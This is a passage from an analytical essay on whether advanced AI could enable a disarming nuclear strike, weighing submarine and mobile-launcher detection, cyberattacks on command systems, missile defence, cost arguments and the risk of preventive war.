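πV > (1 − π)D

If retaliation would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, π has to be above 99 per cent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI, because a country with AGI would dominate its rival in every domain and would not have to fear a second strike. But strategists disagree about whether AGI would remove the rival's ability to strike back.

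Opinions also differ on whether an attack has to be perfect to be useful. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. The American government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A government that takes this view has reason to improve its counterforce weapons long before they could disarm a rival, and its rivals have reason to worry about them.

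### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and nuclear-powered submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) imagines constellations of radar and laser satellites searching the oceans, with underwater drones to follow the submarines they find. AI might also improve the sensors. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) notes that researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These could make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors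 practical at sea, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

Better software cannot remove the trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms. Suppose a navy searches 10 million square kilometres of ocean, divided into 100,000 squares, for five submarines. If its system wrongly reports a submarine in one empty square in a thousand, each search produces about 100 false contacts. Making the system less sensitive reduces the false alarms but makes it miss more submarines. Tom Stefanick explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that random ocean noise also limits how much any algorithm can learn from a signal.

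The defender can make the search harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It can also use new sensors to protect its own submarines. Russia and China keep theirs fairly close to home, where they can guard them with aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Stefanick notes that sensors are also much easier to install and maintain there than in distant waters. He expects submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans.

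Eli Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), which examines the technologies that people expect to expose submarines. He finds that only one, using AI to process sound from passive sonar, can improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. This is fairly strong evidence that radar and laser satellites, as they exist or as engineers now imagine them, will not expose submarines, but it is weaker evidence about sensors that nobody has thought of yet.

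Some countries are more vulnerable to a disarming strike than others. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Chinese and Russian ones are easier to detect and leave from ports near American allies. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was quite good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic. It never followed enough of them to make a disarming strike safe, but the Soviet Union was less secure than its leaders probably believed.

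### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks. These missiles seem more vulnerable to AI than submarines, since satellites can photograph the ground and the United States probably collects more pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China displays its launchers in military parades, which provide plenty of images for training software to recognise them. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and then bombard.

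A launcher parked in a tunnel or under a bridge is invisible from above, however good the software is. The attacker also has to find all the launchers deep inside enemy territory at nearly the same time and destroy them within minutes or hours, while attacking the rest of the arsenal.

Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, and move the real ones at night or under cloud, though radar satellites work in both conditions. It can also drive the trucks faster. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could have reached by the time a missile arrives. In a crisis, the defender could destroy some of the satellites, but this might convince the other side that a war had started. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI.

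These measures are less useful when mobile launchers are not on patrol. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that an attacker would have its best chance in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea and destroy everything else before the enemy could respond. The defender can quickly fix much of this serious weakness by sending more launchers and submarines on patrol, but that would bring higher costs and more accidents, and its rival might mistake the patrols for preparations to attack.

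### Interfering with command systems

A nuclear command system may be the most promising target for an AI-assisted attack, because it depends partly on software. Anthropic's model Mythos has already found previously unknown weaknesses in programs, and Pimpale thinks this ability could help an attacker delay or confuse a country's warning system, though probably not take it over. AI might also make mobile command posts on land and in the air easier to track.

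A delay would mainly help an attacker that was also destroying the weapons because, as Fearon notes, disabling communications is usually temporary.

AI would also be of little help against some parts of a command system. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, and says some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground. An attacker might know exactly where such a bunker was and still be unable to destroy it with a nuclear weapon. Redundant command routes would be difficult to cut all at once, and some use older equipment that a hacker cannot reach through a network.

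The attacker would probably need to stay inside the enemy's networks for a long time, which increases the risk of discovery. It could not safely test its software on the real system, so it would have to test it on a replica built from intelligence about one of the enemy's most closely guarded secrets.

Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control, but is giving other military uses higher priority. Fearon also recommends separating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. Nobody outside government knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more here, because the defences and the flaws are secret.

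### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence would let an attacker miss a few of its rival's weapons, but at present not many. Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors for defending the country against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target.

Decoys could greatly reduce the chance of intercepting even a handful of surviving missiles. Suppose three missiles with one warhead each were on their way, and each US interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success. If the United States fired four interceptors at each missile, the probability of stopping a given missile would be 1 − 0.45^4, or about 96 per cent, and the probability of stopping all three would be 88 per cent. If each missile also released ten decoys that the defenders could not distinguish from warheads, there would be 33 objects to hit with 44 interceptors. With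 one interceptor for each real warhead, the chance of stopping all three would be 0.55^3, or about 17 per cent.

AI could help tell decoys from warheads, predict where the warheads are going, and design lighter and cheaper interceptors. Winter-Levy points out that the software would have to learn from data about the enemy's decoys, and the enemy can hide or falsify that data during its missile tests. The defenders would also have less than 30 minutes to find and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound.

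Cost has been a large obstacle too. In Pimpale's example, a country spends $1 million on another missile and its enemy has to spend $10 million on an interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the advantage would reverse. He suggests a leading country could then afford about 100,000 interceptors in space. Only a small fraction of them would be in range at any moment, because satellites in low orbit are always moving.

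A rival would see a system of this size long before it was finished. The rival could build more missiles, attack the satellites, or deliver its weapons some other way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. Fearon thinks a country facing a nearly perfect missile shield would have an incentive to smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. He admits that an AI might prevent even this, but he cannot see how the country with the shield could ever be sure that the AI had succeeded.

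### Fearon's case and the lack of a rehearsal

In a 2025 chapter, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To end it, AGI would have to enable either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He includes superintelligence in his definition of AGI, so he does not assume that AI will stay at a human level.

He begins with what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or predict a choice that a commander made by tossing a coin in private, so a navy could hide a submarine's route by choosing it at random. It also could not reliably forecast the outcome of a complicated process that depended on details it could not observe. No defence will seem sufficient if people may imagine an AI with any power at all, such as the ability to brainwash every officer in an enemy's chain of command. A country facing such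 an AI would, however, have more serious problems than the loss of its nuclear deterrent.

A disarming strike requires thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work as intended within a short time. An attacker would carry it out once, against an enemy trying to deceive it, and so could not learn from daily experience as the operators of an air traffic system do. Fearon doubts that, without realistic tests, an AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

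An attacker would need to do a great deal of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a method works at least 99 per cent of the time, an engineer needs about 300 realistic trials without a failure. For 99.98 per cent, the number rises to about 15,000. An attacker can test parts of the operation, as the US Navy did when it practised following real Soviet submarines throughout the Cold War. But the attacker cannot find out how an enemy's submarines, trucks and officers would behave during a nuclear attack without starting one.

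Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that combining all the information needed for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, however advanced. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist also thinks AI will be good at deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would help the side hiding as well as the side looking.

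Fearon's argument about confidence is very strong. His case on timing is weaker, because it relies on defenders taking countermeasures, and he accepts that their speed in doing so will depend on politics and organisation. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed without making it safe. In his view this would rarely lead to a planned attack, but could be dangerous in a crisis if each side feared the other was about to strike.

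### Pimpale's case for AI-enabled counterforce

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles that are launched, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argues that all of this is physically possible, and that the main obstacle has been that doing it all is far too expensive.

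Pimpale expects AI to do most of the aerospace industry's design, software and administrative work by the mid-2030s, which could reduce the cost of military equipment about tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, missiles and interceptors much faster than its rival could respond. Pimpale estimates that, once its lead was large enough, the country would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival, even without superintelligent AI.

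He also thinks AI could make an attack more acceptable to the government ordering it. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which he estimates might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate holds only if the attack goes almost exactly as planned, because a single warhead fired back at a large city could kill more people than that.

The evidence for such a large fall in costs is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated both, 31 to 51 per cent of the original costs would remain, mostly for production. The companies would have to cut those remaining costs by about 68 to 80 per cent to achieve a tenfold reduction. AI could do some of this, since production includes engineering work and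 expensive components whose materials cost little. But the companies would still need factories, technicians, fuel and launches.

Pimpale also acknowledges that AI cannot speed up research indefinitely if people have to wait for experiments. This matters particularly for submarine detection, where sensors have to work in a real ocean against real submarines. AI has improved quickly at software since he wrote, so some of the automation he describes may arrive well before the mid-2030s. Cheaper satellites would still not help much if Sanchez is right that they cannot find submarines.

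His strongest point is that a defender may respond more slowly than Fearon expects. Building more missiles is a good response only while it costs less than destroying them. A country that could not automate its own defence industry might fall further behind with each round of the competition, even if it understood what was happening.

### A century of military science in ten years

Pruet and colleagues give an example of how AI could outpace military planning. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, then by 2040 scientists would have done work that would otherwise have taken until about 2130. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines and use them until late this century. Before the last one made its first patrol, detection technology would be 50 years beyond what its designers expected it to face at the end of its life.

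OpenAI's researchers offer this as an illustration and do not predict whether or when it will happen. They say there are very few measurements of how much AI accelerates science and no sound way to project them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be extremely powerful, although the paper quotes sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

A hundred years of research would not necessarily make submarines detectable. A promising signal might turn out to be too weak to use, however long scientists studied it. Some of the research would also produce quieter submarines and better decoys. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the technologies that could help track submarines and mobile launchers could also help countries hide them, get warning of attacks and communicate with their forces.

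The example is more convincing as evidence that countries replace their weapons slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives 2031 as its completion date. If someone discovered in 2032 how to find submarines, the United States could change its patrols and use decoys fairly soon, but developing a new class of submarine would take many years.

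### A temporary gap

A country could therefore become vulnerable for a while even if defenders have the advantage in the long run. Winter-Levy thinks the main question is whether AI turns into military power faster than threatened countries can adapt. If it does, a disarming strike may for a time be much more likely to succeed than before or afterwards.

Much would depend on how visible the change was. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors in space or sensors spread across the ocean, and would have years to respond. It might not notice if the United States found a better way to analyse the satellite pictures it already had. That improvement could expose China's mobile launchers without giving China any reason to add decoys.

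The leading country might still not attack. Its leaders would have to trust an untested system with the survival of their cities, and its armed forces would need time to change their plans even if the AI had improved overnight. Pimpale writes that the United States could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that some Americans believed in the 1980s that they were close to being able to do so again, but the United States did not attack either time.

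A vulnerable country could not rely on this restraint. It might put its missiles on higher alert, give more officers authority to fire them, or plan to launch on warning. It could take all of these steps in days or weeks, much faster than it could build a submarine, but they make accidental nuclear war more likely.

The defender could also attack the rival's AI programme. Pimpale lists sabotage of training runs and strikes on data centres among the defender's options, and warns that the most extreme options would probably start a war. He thinks such attacks would work only if the defender acted early, before the rival had trained the AI that gave it the advantage.

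### Attacking because of a false belief

Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if AI could never make such a strike possible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Uncertainty about the technology holds back a president considering a disarming strike, because she needs to be almost certain that it will work. The same uncertainty may frighten her rival, because he only has to believe that the strike might work.

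Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States will use AI to disarm China, which they would regard as a loss of 100. Their expected loss from doing nothing is 10. They think bombing American data centres would remove the danger, but with a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would be just as bad. Bombing has an expected loss of 4, so it looks better than waiting. The American president, however, may think a disarming strike has a 10 per cent chance of success and have no intention of trying one.

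China could instead protect its weapons. If decoys and extra patrols reduced the chance of losing its deterrent from 10 to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 1, and China should prefer them to bombing unless they were very expensive. Bombing would also probably only delay the danger. An attack is therefore most tempting to leaders who think that they have no time to protect their weapons or that no protection would work.

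The leading country could also attack because it mistakenly believes it can disarm its rival. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's assessment of where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. She expects a president to have doubts, but one who had seen the system succeed at many other difficult tasks might trust it too much.

If Beijing wrongly feared that the United States could find its submarines, Washington would have difficulty correcting the mistake, because it would deny having the ability whether or not it had it. Letting Chinese experts inspect US detection methods might be more convincing, but it would help China hide its submarines better and reveal secrets that the US Navy uses in other operations. China can do more than the United States to ease this fear, by testing how well its own sensors find its submarines and by making changes that would protect them even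 if its estimates were wrong.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that nuclear powers check their weapons and command systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and that officials be careful about describing AI as a decisive "wonder weapon". They also want nuclear specialists to work more closely with AI researchers, since few people know enough about both subjects to tell a government whether its fear is justified.
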